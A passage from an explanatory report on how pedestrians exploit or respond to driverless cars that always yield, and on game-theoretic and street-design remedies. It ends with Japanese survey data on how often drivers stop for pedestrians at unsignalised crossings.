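Selfish acts are also harder to define on the street than in the Trust game, where the second player betrays the first by taking all the points. A woman who crosses in front of a car that has stopped for her isn't acting selfishly, because the car stopped to let her cross. The nearest equivalent to betrayal is stepping out when the car has already waited for several people and could reasonably go next.

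Shirado and colleagues used remote-controlled cars to create a situation closer to real traffic. Without messages or driving aids, one of the two players gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds. When both cars swerved automatically to avoid a crash, the share fell to 4.7%. Automatic braking raised it to 48.6%, because a player whose car had stopped in front of another still had to decide what to do next.

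In another version, the cars braked automatically and then, if the players kept pushing forward, slowed down and swerved. This left a player worse off than giving way voluntarily, and people who couldn't send messages went back to behaving much as they did with automatic braking alone. Players therefore stopped giving way when pushing on had no penalty, not simply because a machine had made the game safe. But both players had the same driving aid, so the experiment didn't test how people behave against a cautious machine.

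Soni and Fox ran an experiment with a real vehicle, asking 27 people to make 20 crossings each in front of it. The small self-driving vehicle used a version of the game of Chicken to decide whether to slow down. A person on board could cut its power at any moment, and he had to do so three times. The three participants involved said they had been deliberately testing him and would have been less aggressive if he hadn't been there. Overall, participants behaved as if a collision were only about as bad as a three-second delay. This is less surprising given that the vehicle moved at 0.2 m/s, far slower than walking pace, and the instructions made people take small steps. The experiment still illustrates how boldly some people act when they know somebody will prevent an accident.

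### What people do in front of driverless cars

The original ghost-driver study, *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), observed 67 people at a crosswalk and a roundabout on the Stanford campus. Most pedestrians crossed without hesitating, and encounters at the crosswalk went smoothly except when the car moved into it just as people were about to walk. But the study was not a good test of whether pedestrians exploit cautious cars, because those at the crosswalk had the right of way and were supposed to go first.

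Nordhoff and colleagues cite other experiments with mixed results. In some, people accepted shorter gaps in front of automated cars. In others, they waited longer for the cars to stop or behaved no differently.

Their own interviews have the advantage that the participants had actually encountered driverless cars, most of them often. Three quarters of those who answered as pedestrians did so at least once a week. The table shows how many of the 52 interviewees mentioned each response, and one person could mention several.

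| Response to driverless cars | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Being more cautious or hesitant | 19 |
| Waiting and letting the car pass | 17 |
| Slowing down to keep a greater distance | 15 |
| Criticising, avoiding, protesting against or attacking the cars | 14 |
| Speeding up to overtake | 10 |
| Taking advantage, for example by cutting in or stepping out in front | 10 |

Nearly twice as many people mentioned caution as mentioned taking advantage. One said they would probably wait for a driverless car to pass instead of crossing in front of it. Another said of merging in front of the cars, "It is very easy to cut them off. They will stop." Because the interviewees included drivers and cyclists, fewer than ten may have been talking about pedestrians. The counts also do not show how often anyone did these things, since a person who steps in front of a robotaxi every day is counted the same as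 someone who tried it once.

People may become bolder with experience. SWOV's *How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?*, from the Dutch road safety institute, reports that cyclists who had already dealt with a self-driving shuttle liked it better but were less inclined to give way to it. Millard-Ball's argument would predict this, since *p* rises as people learn that the vehicle stops. If experience does make people bolder, short experiments with people who have never met a driverless car will underestimate how much pedestrians take advantage of them.

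Drivers lose patience with slow vehicles as well. A report for the Minnesota Department of Transportation mentions anecdotes of drivers following an automated shuttle aggressively and overtaking it at crosswalks. Overtaking there is more dangerous than a pedestrian claiming priority, because the shuttle may have stopped for someone the overtaking driver can't see.

Pedestrians clearly aren't bringing robotaxis to a standstill today, since Waymo could hardly complete some 357,000 rides a week in California if they held up its cars at every corner. This doesn't refute Millard-Ball's prediction, which concerns cars that always yield, whereas Waymo's cars often drove past Fowler. The company's later move to more assertive driving suggests that caution caused problems even if pedestrians weren't exploiting it.

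### Curiosity and hostility

Some people get in front of a driverless car to see what it will do, even though this saves them no time. One of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees waited until the last second before stepping off the kerb and found that this made the car stop. Another cycled more and more slowly in front of a car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, until the car stopped.

Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, call such behaviour griefing, a term from online gaming for harassing other players by using the game in ways its makers didn't intend. They prefer it to "bullying" because some people were only playing. In five ghost-driver studies in three countries over four years, they saw ten instances, ranging from playful to aggressive. They don't give the ten as a share of the people who met the cars, but if the other studies were roughly as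 large as Rothenbücher and colleagues', griefing was uncommon.

Pedestrians' reactions also varied from place to place. The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public's Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles* describes playful pedestrians in Mexico City who nudged their friends when they saw nobody at the wheel, while some people in the Netherlands found the car creepy and wanted to get away from it. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (Li, Currano and colleagues, 2020) reports a Dutch field study of 130 people in which groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than people on their own did, but looked at an ordinary car for less time. An audience may therefore encourage people to play with the cars.

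Pedestrians' curiosity about driverless cars should fade as the cars become ordinary, though Moore and colleagues say it is unclear how long that will take. Over the same period, more pedestrians could get into the habit of going first, because it saves them time however familiar the cars are. If a company counts only the total number of times people obstruct its cars, these trends could offset each other and the company could miss both.

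Hostility towards driverless cars is different from taking advantage of their caution. Gizmodo cites a New York Times report of 20 acts of vandalism against Waymo's cars in Arizona between 2017 and the end of 2018, including slashed tyres and a pointed gun. Hackaday's *Coning Cars For Fun And Non-Profit* (2023) describes how the activist group Safe Street Rebel disabled Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco that year by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The group wanted companies to stop making the public bear the burden of developing the technology. The protesters weren't trying to cross the road, so their actions offer little evidence of how pedestrians respond to courteous cars.

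Some of the anger comes from the cars' failures. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes residents who complained that the cars blocked intersections, bike lanes and buses. One had seen driverless cars stop at a green light in the middle lane of Hyde Street in San Francisco while ambulances were trying to pass. A driver who cuts in front of a car like that may just be trying to get around it.

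A robotaxi's caution becomes a weakness when people want to trap its passenger. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car Is A Reminder* discusses a case in which people harassed a passenger in a Waymo that couldn't get away, although he called the emergency services and the company. In other incidents, people tried to cover the cars' cameras and sensors. Attackers have a reason to step aside for a human driver, who might edge forward or drive off, but not for a robotaxi that will not move towards a person. The Autopian sees no good solution, because a car that could force its way out would also be more dangerous to everyone else. There are too few such cases to show how common this harassment is, but they matter more than their number suggests, because feeling trapped is much worse for a passenger than a delay of a few seconds.

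### Pedestrians who have the right of way

Much of what looks like exploitation in the game of Chicken is the law working as intended. In California, a driver must yield to someone crossing in a crosswalk. A pedestrian who waits for human drivers because she fears them, but walks out in front of a robotaxi because she trusts it to stop, is using a right she always had. Millard-Ball starts from the premise that pedestrians today give way even when they shouldn't have to. For pedestrians, the change he predicts is partly an improvement, and he suggests that planners could use it to create streets designed more for people on foot.

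"Exploitation" should have a narrower meaning on the street than in a money game. It fits someone who leaps out in front of a close car or stands in a crosswalk to hold up traffic, both of which California law forbids. It could also fit someone who crosses away from a crosswalk and forces a robotaxi to brake when she would have waited for a human driver. It doesn't fit someone who crosses slowly because she is 85. Moore and colleagues point out that any behaviour that delays a car could be a problem for its developer, but such behaviour includes much ordinary walking.

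The definition of algorithm exploitation also requires that people take advantage of the machine more than they would of an equally cooperative person. To measure this, researchers would have to compare how people behave at the same crossing in front of driverless cars and human drivers who yield equally often. None of the street studies described here made this comparison. If people step out more often in front of robotaxis only because robotaxis stop more often, they would presumably do the same in front of human drivers who stopped as often.

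A car can still get stuck even if every pedestrian crosses lawfully. If one arrives every two seconds on average, the car waits about 99 seconds for a gap, delaying its passengers and any bus behind it.

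## Keeping a yielding vehicle from getting stuck

Designers can shorten that 99-second wait by giving pedestrians a reason to let the car go, or by changing the street or the route so that the car finds a gap sooner. Researchers have mostly tried the first approach, partly because of a trial of an automated minibus that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. According to *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018), the trial suggested that people regularly push in front of such a vehicle once they learn that it stops for any obstacle. Some pedestrians did it just for fun, delaying commuters.

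### How Sequential Chicken works

In the one-shot game of Chicken, each side decides once, but a real pedestrian and a real car can change speed several times before they reach the crossing point. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) therefore splits the encounter into a series of small games, a model known as Sequential Chicken.

The model divides both paths into boxes, numbered by their distance from the point where the paths cross, and divides time into turns. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian choose at the same time whether to move one box (slow) or two (fast). They can see each other's positions but can't signal, swerve or stop. If both end a turn in box 0 or 1, they crash. The crash zone is two boxes deep so that neither can jump over it by going fast. The model again measures the harm of a crash in seconds of delay.

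Let *v*(*y*, *x*) be what the two sides can expect to lose when the car is *y* boxes away and the pedestrian is *x* boxes away, if both play as well as possible from there. It is the value of a game with these four outcomes:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
| Car fast | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

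Anyone who goes slow also loses half a turn. The equation is recursive because each position's value depends on the values of positions closer to the crossing point. Solving it means starting at that point and working outwards.

Playing well usually means choosing at random with the right odds. A game like this also has solutions in which one side always goes first, but two strangers can't agree in advance on who that should be. *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues, 2020) points out that Millard-Ball leaves the choice to local norms. Fox and colleagues instead look for a solution that both players would reach without communicating. If the two have the same costs and are equally far away, each goes slow with the same probability.

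### Two positions solved by hand

Suppose a turn lasts one second, so going slow delays a player by half a second, and a crash is as bad as a three-second delay. When both players are two boxes away, they are already certain to crash, because going slow takes a player to box 1 and going fast takes them to box 0.

At three boxes, they still have a choice. If one goes fast and the other slow, the first lands in box 1 and the second in box 2, and on the next turn the leader gets clear before the other arrives. If both go fast, they crash at once. If both go slow, they reach the hopeless position at two boxes. The pedestrian's losses are therefore:

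| | Car slow | Car fast |
|---|---|---|
| She goes slow | 3.5 s | 0.5 s |
| She goes fast | 0 s | 3 s |

If the car goes slow with probability *q*, she loses an average of 3.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) seconds by going slow and 3(1 − *q*) seconds by going fast. These are equal at *q* = 5/12, or 42%, so she has no reason to prefer either. The same reasoning applies to the car, so each goes slow 42% of the time and loses 1.75 seconds on average. If a crash counts as a loss of *C* seconds, the probability of going slow is 1/2 − 1/(4*C*), which approaches one half as *C* grows.

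At four boxes, two fast players land at two boxes and lose three seconds each. Two slow players land at three boxes and lose 0.5 + 1.75 = 2.25 seconds each. If only one goes slow, that player must go slow again on the next turn to avoid a crash, and loses one second in total. Going slow and going fast are now equally good when 2.25*q* + (1 − *q*) = 3(1 − *q*), so *q* is 47%.

Continuing outwards gives 37% at five boxes, 27% at six and 3% at ten. The percentage rises as the players approach because going fast becomes more dangerous, while the delay from going slow hardly changes. If both go fast ten boxes away, they still have time to avoid a crash and lose only about a second on average from their new position, whereas three boxes away they crash. The rise is uneven because it also matters whether the number of boxes is odd or even.

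Players in the model also sometimes collide, however much they want to avoid it. Even if a crash is vastly worse than any delay, two players who both start ten boxes away crash in about one encounter in 55, and two who start twenty boxes away crash in one in 6,765. These rates don't predict crashes on real streets, because a real car could stop and the model doesn't allow that. But Fox and colleagues conclude more generally that when position is the only signal, the best strategies must include some chance of a collision.

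### The first test with a real vehicle

OpenPodcar2, the small vehicle in Soni and Fox's experiment, used this model. Twice a second, the software extended the pedestrian's path in a straight line and calculated when she and the vehicle would each reach the point where their paths crossed. If they would arrive close enough in time to collide, the software played a turn of the game and either kept the vehicle's speed or halved it.

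The recordings contained 572 moments of conflict, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of them. This figure is weak evidence of who would go first on a street, because the experimenter on board changed the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to produce as many close encounters as possible. The vehicle started closer if the pedestrian had gone first and farther away if she had not, which pushes the results towards an even split. One crossing could also contain several of the 572 moments, so they are not all separate encounters.

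Between four metres and one metre from the crossing point, pedestrians became more likely to slow down as they got closer, much as the model predicts. In the last metre, nearly all of them gave way, whereas the model's players would still go fast about half the time. The model fits the whole pattern best with the crash cost of about three seconds mentioned earlier.

The figure may be so low because the participants were avoiding something milder than a collision. In the model, a "crash" is any moment when both parties are in the boxes around the crossing point, so it includes near misses that only make someone uncomfortable. The safety stop may also have lowered the figure, because participants who misjudged the vehicle could expect to fail a crossing but not to get hurt.

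The vehicle's behaviour may have lowered the figure further. Its software was set to treat a crash as equal to a delay of 100 seconds, which makes it go slow about half the time even from ten boxes away. Soni and Fox fitted the pedestrians' choices as if both sides weighed crashes against delays in the same way. A pedestrian who noticed that the vehicle often slowed down could sensibly have pressed on, even if she dreaded a collision.

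Earlier experiments suggest that how bad people consider a crash, compared with a delay, depends mainly on how safe they feel. In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, by Camara, Cosar and colleagues, pairs of volunteers took turns walking towards each other across a grid, and behaved as if bumping into each other was as bad as losing two thirds of a turn. For other pairs, who walked freely, it was about half a turn. But *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reports that in virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, people acted as if avoiding a crash was worth almost any delay.

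This vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s. A car at 40 km/h moves 56 times as fast and carries about 3,100 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. The experiment therefore can't show how readily people would give way to a car in traffic, or whether a car could play this game at such speeds without hurting anyone. It also doesn't show that the method saves time, because Soni and Fox did not run the same crossings with a vehicle that always yielded.

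The researchers hid pedestrians from the software that normally steers around obstacles, so only the person on board could be relied on to stop the vehicle before it hit someone. A robotaxi using the same method would have to keep its emergency braking, and pedestrians who know that it will brake have less reason to believe that it won't yield.

### Punishing people who push in

A car could instead cooperate by default and retaliate only against people who take advantage of it. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this with human drivers in an online game. The participant and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took, so they could earn more by forcing the car to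 back off the bridge.

A Stackelberg punishment is the behaviour that gives the car its best result while holding the other driver's earnings to a chosen limit, assuming the driver responds by earning as much as they can. With a limit of two cents, the car drove onto the bridge first and blocked it for 18 seconds. It did this only in the round after a participant had bullied it, and it sounded its horn to show why.

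In the control group, where the car was purely cautious, all 16 participants who bullied it once did so again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced punishment. People in the control group knew they were behaving badly, as only 32% called their own driving fair, compared with 73% in the punished group. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the punishment from that of the horn.

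This would be hard to apply to pedestrians. The participants met the same car 20 times in a row, but a car at a crossing usually meets a different person each time. To punish the right person, a company would have to recognise pedestrians and keep records of them, and Camara and Fox warn that such personal models would raise problems under European data protection law. A car also can't do much to block someone who can walk round it. When the car in the game held up a rude driver for 18 seconds, it also delayed its own passengers.

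### Weighing inconvenience and selfishness

Another approach builds consideration into the calculation the car makes before it moves. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) add the cost that the car imposes on another driver to the car's own cost:

total cost = own cost + *λ* × max(0, other's cost − other's cost in the alternative)

The weight *λ* sets how much the car's effect on the other person counts in its decisions. The "alternative" is what would have happened to that person otherwise, and the paper tries three versions of it: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as before.

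The choice of alternative can matter more than the weight *λ*. Suppose that driving on makes a pedestrian wait five seconds, and that yielding delays the car by 4.4 seconds. If the alternative is a road without the car, driving on delays her by five seconds, so the car yields if *λ* is above 0.88. If the alternative is the car carrying on as before, driving on adds no delay because she would have waited anyway, so the car drives on whatever *λ* is. The decision also changes with the alternative in the paper's own simulation of a driver turning right, where the self-driving car goes first under the third alternative and slows down under the other two.

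In the paper's simulations, more courteous cars left larger gaps when they merged, and adding the courtesy term also made predictions of real drivers' behaviour more accurate. But a fixed weight on courtesy doesn't free a car that is stuck among pedestrians, because a car that yields to one person will make the same calculation and yield to each similar person who follows. A designer could add a penalty that grows with the time the car has already waited, so that it would eventually stop yielding. The car would then need a safe way to take its turn.

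Schwarting and colleagues (2019) estimate how selfish the other road user is, using a measure psychologists call social value orientation. A person with angle *φ* weighs her own gain by cos *φ* and the other's by sin *φ*. At 0° she cares only about herself, and at 45° she cares equally about both. If stepping out saves a pedestrian five seconds and delays the car by eight, she should do it when 5 cos *φ* is greater than 8 sin *φ*, which means her angle is below 32°. A car that could estimate her angle from her movements could better judge when to go.

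But watching a pedestrian stand at the kerb for a few seconds reveals little about her character. Software could instead infer it from her age, sex or clothing, which Camara and Fox describe as a form of prejudice that may conflict with equality law. The method could also encourage selfishness, because if the car yields to pedestrians who seem selfish and goes ahead of those who seem considerate, everyone has a reason to seem selfish.

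### Creeping, warning and rerouting

A driver stuck in a crowd often creeps forward until people make way, and pedestrians will probably understand a driverless car that does the same. At 1 m/s, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² needs only 45 centimetres to stop. It can stop in time for an adult who walks across its path, but it may not for a toddler who falls against the bumper. A car should therefore creep only into empty space, so it may stay stuck in a dense crowd.

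In Britain, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission were consulting in November 2018 on whether automated vehicles should ever be allowed to "edge through pedestrians" (TransportXtra, *Law review for automated vehicles*, 2018). Cycling Scotland (2019) was pleased that the commissions had not yet reached a conclusion, because it thought the technology was still far from ready.

A car can also play a short spoken message, such as "Moving off when clear", to request a turn. This is gentler than a horn and gives people time to respond, but it works only for those who can hear and understand it and are willing to wait. A horn adds urgency but may startle someone who can't cross any faster.

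Rerouting doesn't require pedestrians to do anything differently. If the wait outside a railway station averages 99 seconds and a detour takes an extra minute, the detour saves an average of 39 seconds. A fleet operator can learn which corners to avoid at which hours, and can ask passengers to walk to a pick-up point on a quieter street. However, detours add traffic to other streets, and passengers who can't walk far can't use a pick-up point that is far away.

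### Changing the street or the law

Small changes to a street can greatly shorten the wait. The 99-second average is for a car that needs an eight-second gap between pedestrians who arrive two seconds apart on average. Narrowing the crossing from two lanes to one lets each person get clear about 2.7 seconds sooner, so the car needs a gap of only 5.3 seconds. The average wait then drops to 21 seconds, with no change in how the car yields. The drop is this large because the wait grows exponentially with the length of the gap the car needs.

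Traffic lights guarantee the car a turn. If pedestrians get 45 seconds of every minute and cars get 15, a single car that arrives at random waits an average of 17 seconds, and pedestrians wait an average of 1.9 seconds, counting those who don't wait at all. The city has to pay for the lights, and pedestrians can no longer cross whenever they arrive. PACTS, a British transport safety charity, told the law commissions that driverless systems might work safely only in certain conditions, probably including low speeds and clearly defined space for vehicles. If that meant fencing off roads, pedestrians would have to walk farther to cross.

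Legislators could also make pedestrians more reluctant to step out. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) models a car with the right of way and a pedestrian who fears being caught jaywalking. When her fear is mild, one possible outcome is that she crosses half the time and the car slows three quarters of the time, which is dangerous because neither knows what the other will do. When her fear is strong enough, the only possible outcome is that she waits and the car keeps its speed.

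This model uses invented payoffs and leaves out police who don't enforce the rule and pedestrians who don't know about it. It also assumes the car has priority, so it doesn't support fining people at crossings where they have the right of way. Cycling UK (2019) wanted the rules to change in the opposite direction, and asked for a Highway Code that puts more responsibility on the road users who create the most danger, with automated vehicles programmed to follow it.

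### Whether a car may threaten a person

Sequential Chicken works because pedestrians can't be sure that the car will yield. One objection is that a machine should never gain priority by threatening a person. A pedestrian risks her life, while the passenger risks only a few minutes' delay. Camara and Fox find that the side that a collision would hurt more has to yield more often. By this logic, the party with less to lose gets priority, whoever has the right of way. They accept that it would be unethical to program a car to provoke occasional crashes, and they warn that a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated.

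One reply is that human drivers already do this. Camara, Romano and colleagues describe drivers who drive straight at a pedestrian at full speed, or even accelerate, to make her return to the pavement. But people tolerate this partly because they can't prevent it, and a driver who misjudges it may face prosecution. A company that programs the same behaviour chooses it deliberately, in advance, for thousands of cars.

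Bluffing, in which the car keeps its speed as if it won't yield but always brakes if someone steps out, doesn't work. Pedestrians who meet the fleet every day will discover the bluff and stop believing it. Also, a car still travelling at 40 km/h when it is 15 metres away can't stop in time for someone who steps out.

Camara and Fox's own answer is that a car can make pedestrians uncomfortable instead of putting them in danger. They draw on proxemics, the study of how much space people like to keep around them. The anthropologist Edward Hall put the edge of a person's intimate zone at 45 centimetres and that of the personal zone at 1.2 metres. A car that comes close enough to make a pushy pedestrian uneasy penalizes her slightly, and if it does this often enough, it never needs to hit anyone.

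In the earlier example, a pedestrian faces a five-second wait, and a one in 200,000 risk of a crash is enough to keep her on the kerb. If the worst she expects is discomfort as bad as a ten-second wait, she must expect it at least half the time to stay there. Discomfort as bad as a three-second wait, the value that best fitted Soni and Fox's experiment, would never be enough. Mild discomfort may therefore be too weak to work, and a car has to come closer or move faster to cause more.

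It is also hard for a car to make a pedestrian uncomfortable without putting her in danger. Camara and Fox define a trust zone, in which the pedestrian can no longer get out of the way but the car can still stop. For a car 1.8 metres wide at 10 km/h, with a half-second reaction time and hard braking, and a pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s, the zone extends from about 2.0 to 3.8 metres. They match this zone to the distance at which people usually interact with strangers. If a car comes this close to make her uneasy, she is safe only if it brakes in time.

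Discomfort also affects the wrong people. It would hardly trouble a teenager playing with the car, but it could keep an anxious or frail person from using a crossing at all. Camara and Fox mention other small penalties that have been proposed, including jets of water and screens that publicly shame pedestrians. These avoid bringing the car closer, but the software must distinguish someone who is blocking the car on purpose from someone who has stopped because she is confused or in pain.

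The best argument for putting some pressure on pedestrians is that endless waiting harms people too. That is a good reason to get traffic moving, but it justifies a threat only where a narrower crossing, a traffic light or a detour wouldn't work.

### Who bears the delay and the risk

The methods differ most in whom they make wait and whom they put in danger.

| Method | Who loses time | Who bears the added risk |
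|---|---|---|
| Always yielding | Passengers and traffic behind | Drivers behind, if the car stops abruptly |
| Sequential Chicken | Whoever gives way | Mainly pedestrians |
| Punishing repeat offenders | The offender, passengers and anyone stuck behind | Few people, if the car only blocks the way |
| Courtesy weights | Depends on the weight and the alternative | Pedestrians, if the weight is low |
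| Estimating selfishness | People who seem considerate | People the software misjudges |
| Creeping | Passengers and pedestrians | Anyone close to the car, especially small children |
| Spoken warnings or a horn | Pedestrians who make way | People who can't hear, or who startle easily |
| Rerouting | Passengers | People on the other street |
| Narrowing the crossing | Drivers who have to slow down | Cyclists, if the lane becomes too tight |
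| Traffic lights | Cars and pedestrians in turn | People who cross against the light |
| Fines for pedestrians | Pedestrians | Pedestrians, if drivers stop looking out for them |

At a busy crossing where pedestrians have priority, it makes sense to start with a narrower road, a traffic light or a different route, because these shorten the wait without relying on pedestrians' fear of the car. Sequential Chicken is better suited to small delivery robots in pedestrian areas, where nobody has a clear right of way, the robots can move at walking pace, and a bump would do little harm, much as in the OpenPodcar2 experiment.

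## How drivers' courtesy differs between places and changes over time

Pedestrians learn what to expect of a car from the human drivers around them, and drivers yield far more often in some places than in others. Japan has unusually good data on these differences. One traffic law covers the whole country, and the Japan Automobile Federation (JAF), a motorists' organisation, has counted how many cars stop for pedestrians in all 47 prefectures every year since 2016.

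Article 38 of Japan's Road Traffic Act requires drivers to stop for anyone who is on a crossing or about to use it. They must also approach slowly enough to stop, unless there is clearly nobody about to cross. *STOP!交通ハラスメント* (2024), an adult-education newsletter from 新潟県立生涯学習推進センター, lists the usual penalty for the driver of an ordinary car as 9,000 yen and two licence points. Stopping for a waiting pedestrian is therefore strictly a legal duty in Japan rather than a courtesy, but for years hardly any drivers did it.

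### How the survey works

JAF staff act as the pedestrians. They cross 50 times at each of two unsignalised crossings per prefecture, always standing in the same position and starting in the same way, according to Honda's article on why Nagano leads the survey, *なぜ長野県は「信号機のない横断歩道」の一時停止率が全国で最も高いのか？*. JAF keeps the locations secret but has used the same ones since the survey began.

In 2019, the staff worked only in dry weather, on weekdays in late August between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. The crossings were on roads with a centre line, one lane each way and speed limits of about 40 to 60 km/h. Observers counted 9,730 private cars and trucks. That is about 200 per prefecture, so chance alone can shift a prefecture's result by about seven percentage points either way.

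Two crossings also can't represent a whole prefecture. A company that copied JAF's method in three cities in Aomori Prefecture found stopping rates from 66.2% to 78.9% (ムジコ・クリエイト's *信号機のない横断歩道３市の停止率 調査結果*, 2025). Results can also vary widely between visits to the same crossing. *Analysis of vehicle behavior at unsignalized crosswalks* (Mishima, Takada and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36%, 64% and 62% of vehicles stopped on three visits to one Tokyo crossing, though the first visit covered only 14 vehicles.

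Stopping rates also depend on which pedestrians a survey uses. 福島 points out that research on these crossings assumes someone who has stopped and is facing the road, whereas real people approach in many ways. At the main gate of Ehime University, where he filmed ordinary pedestrians, drivers stopped much less often than in JAF's survey. In Miyagi Prefecture, a company working for the police watched ordinary pedestrians at 11 crossings in August 2023 and saw 496 of 550 vehicles stop, or 90.2% (Miyagi Prefectural Police's *信号機のない横断歩道でのドライバーの一時停止状況*), compared with the 51.4% JAF had found there two years earlier. Some of that increase may be real, but much of it could come from the choice of crossings.

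JAF's figures are therefore more useful for tracking change over time than for predicting what drivers will do at a particular crossing. They count only vehicles that stopped, so the share that yielded, including those that only slowed, was probably higher.

### From one driver in thirteen to three in five

*千葉県船橋市におけるRRFBの実証実験の報告* (吉村, 2026) compares JAF's national results with the number of tickets police issued to drivers for obstructing pedestrians. The 2026 result comes from *信号機ない横断歩道の一時停止率、大分県39.4％で最下位* (大分合同新聞, 2026).

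| Year | Vehicles that stopped | Police tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7.6% | 111,142 |
| 2017 | 8.5% | 145,292 |
| 2018 | 8.6% | 181,290 |
| 2019 | 17.1% | 229,395 |
| 2020 | 21.3% | 290,532 |
| 2021 | 30.6% | 325,796 |
| 2022 | 39.8% | 336,504 |
| 2023 | 45.1% | 312,250 |
| 2024 | 53.0% | 323,268 |
| 2025 | 56.7% | 301,152 |
| 2026 | 61.1% | – |

The share of vehicles that stop for pedestrians varies widely between prefectures. In 2021, it was 85.2% in Nagano, compared with 12.1% in Tokyo and 10.3% in Okayama (Miyagi Prefectural Police's summary of the 2021 survey). The next table shows how the share changed in five prefectures over the period when the national rate rose fastest. The figures come from Gifu Prefectural Police's *RAI・REN通信* (2023), 下野新聞's *TEAM STOP TOCHIGI* campaign page (2026) and 北海道警察's *交通安全情報№54* (2022).

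| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagano | 58.6% | 68.6% | 72.4% | 85.2% | 82.9% |
| Gifu | 2.2% | 16.0% | 19.7% | 35.5% | 57.0% |
| Mie | 1.4% | 3.4% | 27.1% | 47.0% | 49.6% |
| Tochigi | 0.9% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 31.0% | 44.9% |
| Hokkaido | 4.2% | 24.6% | 22.4% | 25.6% | 25.2% |

Nagano had Japan's highest stopping rate every year from 2016 to 2024, with 84.4% in 2023 (長野県警察) and 87.0% in 2024 (Nagano Central Police Station's newsletter for safe-driving managers, 2025). Tochigi, north of Tokyo, had the lowest in 2018, at under 1%. By 2023 it had risen to 74.8% and third place, but it then slipped to 67.9% in 2024 and 67.8% in 2025. Unlike the rise, the seven-point drop is small enough to be chance, though the local newspaper's campaign page attributes it to a moment's slackness.

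Oita, in the south-west, came last in 2026 with 39.4%. Four years earlier, that would have been almost exactly the national average.

### Tickets, publicity and habit

Police issued about a tenth fewer tickets in 2025 than in 2022, but more drivers stopped for pedestrians, so there were fewer offenders to catch. If about as many pedestrians were waiting at crossings each year, a driver who failed to stop was about a quarter more likely to get a ticket in 2025 than in 2022, and almost six times as likely as in 2016. The drop in tickets therefore doesn't show that enforcement stopped mattering after 2022.

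However, the timing does not fit a simple effect of enforcement. Tickets rose by 63% between 2016 and 2018, but the stopping rate hardly changed. The rate then doubled between the 2018 and 2019 surveys. During that year, the National Police Agency held a nationwide publicity week on pedestrian priority, which it had announced in a letter to the transport ministry in November 2018. The agency was also strengthening its guidance to drivers, so the effect of the publicity is hard to separate from that of the guidance.

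Nagano also didn't get ahead by handing out more tickets than other prefectures. Its police more than doubled the number between 2015 and 2019, to 3,264, but that was about 1.4% of the national total in a prefecture with about 1.6% of the population. Nagano was already far ahead in 2016, when 48.3% of drivers stopped, before most of the increase in tickets. Police can enforce a rule more effectively when most people already follow it, and so few drivers in Nagano failed to stop that each one who did was still more than twice as likely to get a ticket as the average offender in Japan.

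Local people explain Nagano's lead partly by a custom among schoolchildren, who turn and bow to the driver after crossing. A road safety official in the prefectural police told Honda that these children may grow up to be drivers who stop. Road safety instructors in Nagano said they did not set out to teach the custom, and a primary school head said younger pupils copied it from older ones. The custom may have helped Nagano over decades, but no similar custom can explain why the rate in Tochigi rose by 74 points in five years.

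Drivers' expectations of each other could explain such rapid changes better. In a 2017 JAF poll, 44.9% of respondents thought drivers failed to stop because oncoming cars would not stop either, and 33.5% mentioned the fear of being hit from behind. Both reasons become weaker as more drivers stop, so pressure from the police or a campaign could start a change that continues by itself. Nagano's instructors said that few drivers there tailgate, which fits this explanation. It is plausible, but the poll doesn't test it.

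Several prefectures have improved sharply after coming last. Miyagi rose from last in 2020 to fourth in 2021, and Niigata, last in 2023, raised its stopping rate from 23.2% to 49.0% in 2024. In Tochigi, a police officer told 下野新聞's *栃木県停止率44.9％！！* (2022) that coming last had led to years of publicity and enforcement. The police made a series of videos, the first about escaping from "the Tochigi that won't stop", and showed them online, on digital signs and in cinemas. Okayama, last in 2021, got a ninja-themed video from a local Toyota dealer and improved greatly the next year, but SoraNews24's *Okayama ninja video credited with drastically improving traffic manners* (2023) concedes that there is no evidence the video was the cause.

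Embarrassment may well have prompted these efforts. But a prefecture that comes last has often also had an unlucky year, so it would probably do better in the next survey even without a campaign. Some campaigns had disappointing results. In November 2019, Oita Prefectural Police's *横断歩道における歩行者優先の徹底について（通達）* ordered officers to make drivers respect pedestrians' priority, because the prefecture was below the national average. Oita has since improved, but more slowly than the rest of the country. Hokkaido's rate stayed at about 25% from 2019 to 2022 while the national rate more than doubled, although its drivers were subject to the same law and national publicity.

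The survey cannot separate the effects of tickets, videos, news coverage and other drivers' behaviour, because they all changed together and there was no comparison group of prefectures without these changes.

### A flashing beacon in Funabashi

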